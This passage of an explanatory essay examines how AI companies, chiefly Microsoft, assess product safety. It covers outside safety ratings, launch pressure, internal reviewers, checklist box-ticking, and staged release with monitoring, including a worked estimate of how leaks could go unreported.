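Outside organisations also grade companies' risk management. In July 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20%, and no company scored above 35%. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Google DeepMind a C for safety overall and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The best grade was a C+. The panel did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

The raters rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may give a careful but secretive company a low grade. They also concentrate on extreme dangers from advanced models, so a company could improve its grade without fixing missing audit logs. Both ratings predate Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The ratings are evidence that the companies' public commitments fall well short of what outside specialists want, but they don't show how often the reviewers miss a flaw in an ordinary product.

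### Launch pressure

Critics say competition leaves reviewers too little time. Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, called this competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that AI companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

There is some evidence that assessments catch problems that later occur. OpenAI warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing too quickly, according to Business Today (2023). Microsoft went ahead, then had to restrict the chatbot's replies and spend months making longer conversations work properly. OpenAI was later similarly criticized because its staff had about a week to complete safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024.

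According to the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said that the testers had senior executives' full support and had rehearsed the tests. They had also agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because managers can accept bad news more easily if they still have something to release, but it would not have helped with a flaw that took more than a week to find.

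Microsoft listed one outside model, DeepSeek's R1, after about ten days, but held another, Grok 4, back for roughly two months after bad test results. These decisions suggest that Microsoft is under pressure to launch quickly but will sometimes delay a release anyway. However, Grok had just caused a public scandal, so the delay also protected Microsoft's reputation. A delay to a popular Microsoft product that had attracted no bad publicity would be stronger evidence, but the company has not described one in detail.

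### Reviewers on the payroll

Company reviewers know the product and can see records that outsiders can't. But they work for people who want to sell it, and Jones's case shows that an employee's objection may achieve little. He warned Microsoft through its internal channels, yet felt he had to write to a regulator.

Microsoft addresses this partly by keeping its AI Red Team separate from the product teams and letting employees report concerns anonymously. In October, Ghosh (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Urges 'Emergency Brake' For AI Research* that Brad Smith, the company's president, had also asked governments for clear rules on AI safety and independent assessments. Smith helps lead the council that oversees Microsoft's own reviews, so his request is an unusually direct acknowledgement that internal checks are not enough. Microsoft doesn't need a law to let outside testers publish their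 findings on products such as Copilot Cowork without its approval.

### Box-ticking

A team can also complete every form without learning anything. The GovGPT assessment in New Zealand came close to this. Its summary listed one harm, and its sign-off row was blank. Companies reply that standard forms make busy teams consider risks they would otherwise skip, and the checklist study partly supports this.

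The best evidence that an assessment is more than box-ticking is a product that changed because of it. Microsoft can cite Smart Impression, its tool for radiologists, which stays off until a doctor asks for it. But Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year and describes only a few. Readers could begin to tell whether Smart Impression was typical if Microsoft published the share of reviews that led to a new safeguard, a narrower release or a delay.

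### Staged release and monitoring

Companies also argue that some problems appear only when real people use a product. Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing at Microsoft, said in 2023 that a company can't perfect a product in the laboratory and has to try it out on people. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him but argues that developers should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

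Mehdi is right that no company can rule out every rare failure before release, but a company can limit the public's exposure to those failures by starting with a few people who know the product is new and expanding only if it works well. Microsoft first offered MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, to selected customers in a private preview, and opened a public preview in August 2026 after broader testing.

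Suppose the phone company releases its assistant to 5% of customers, who have 500,000 conversations with it, and the assistant leaks a record once in every 100,000 conversations. The company should expect about five leaks, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. But if customers report only one leak in ten, there is about a 61% chance that the company hears of none. Its managers might then release the assistant to everyone, believing that there were no leaks in the trial.

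Staged release depends on monitoring. Microsoft has added a system that searches Microsoft 365 Copilot's logs for prompt injection, memory poisoning and jailbreaks that take several messages. In 2025 it also wrote instructions for handling incidents on 13 topics, and staff practise using them. These measures could shorten the time between an attack and a fix, although Microsoft doesn't publish how long that takes.

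Most of the threats Microsoft lists for this system involve someone attacking or misusing the product, and bad advice is harder to spot than these. If Copilot Health tells a traveller with a blood clot that she has strained a muscle, the log will contain a polite answer and perhaps a thank-you from a satisfied user. Microsoft could find these mistakes by asking doctors to review a random sample of real conversations, with the users' permission. Otherwise, the company may hear about the mistake only if she connects her later illness with the answer and reports it.
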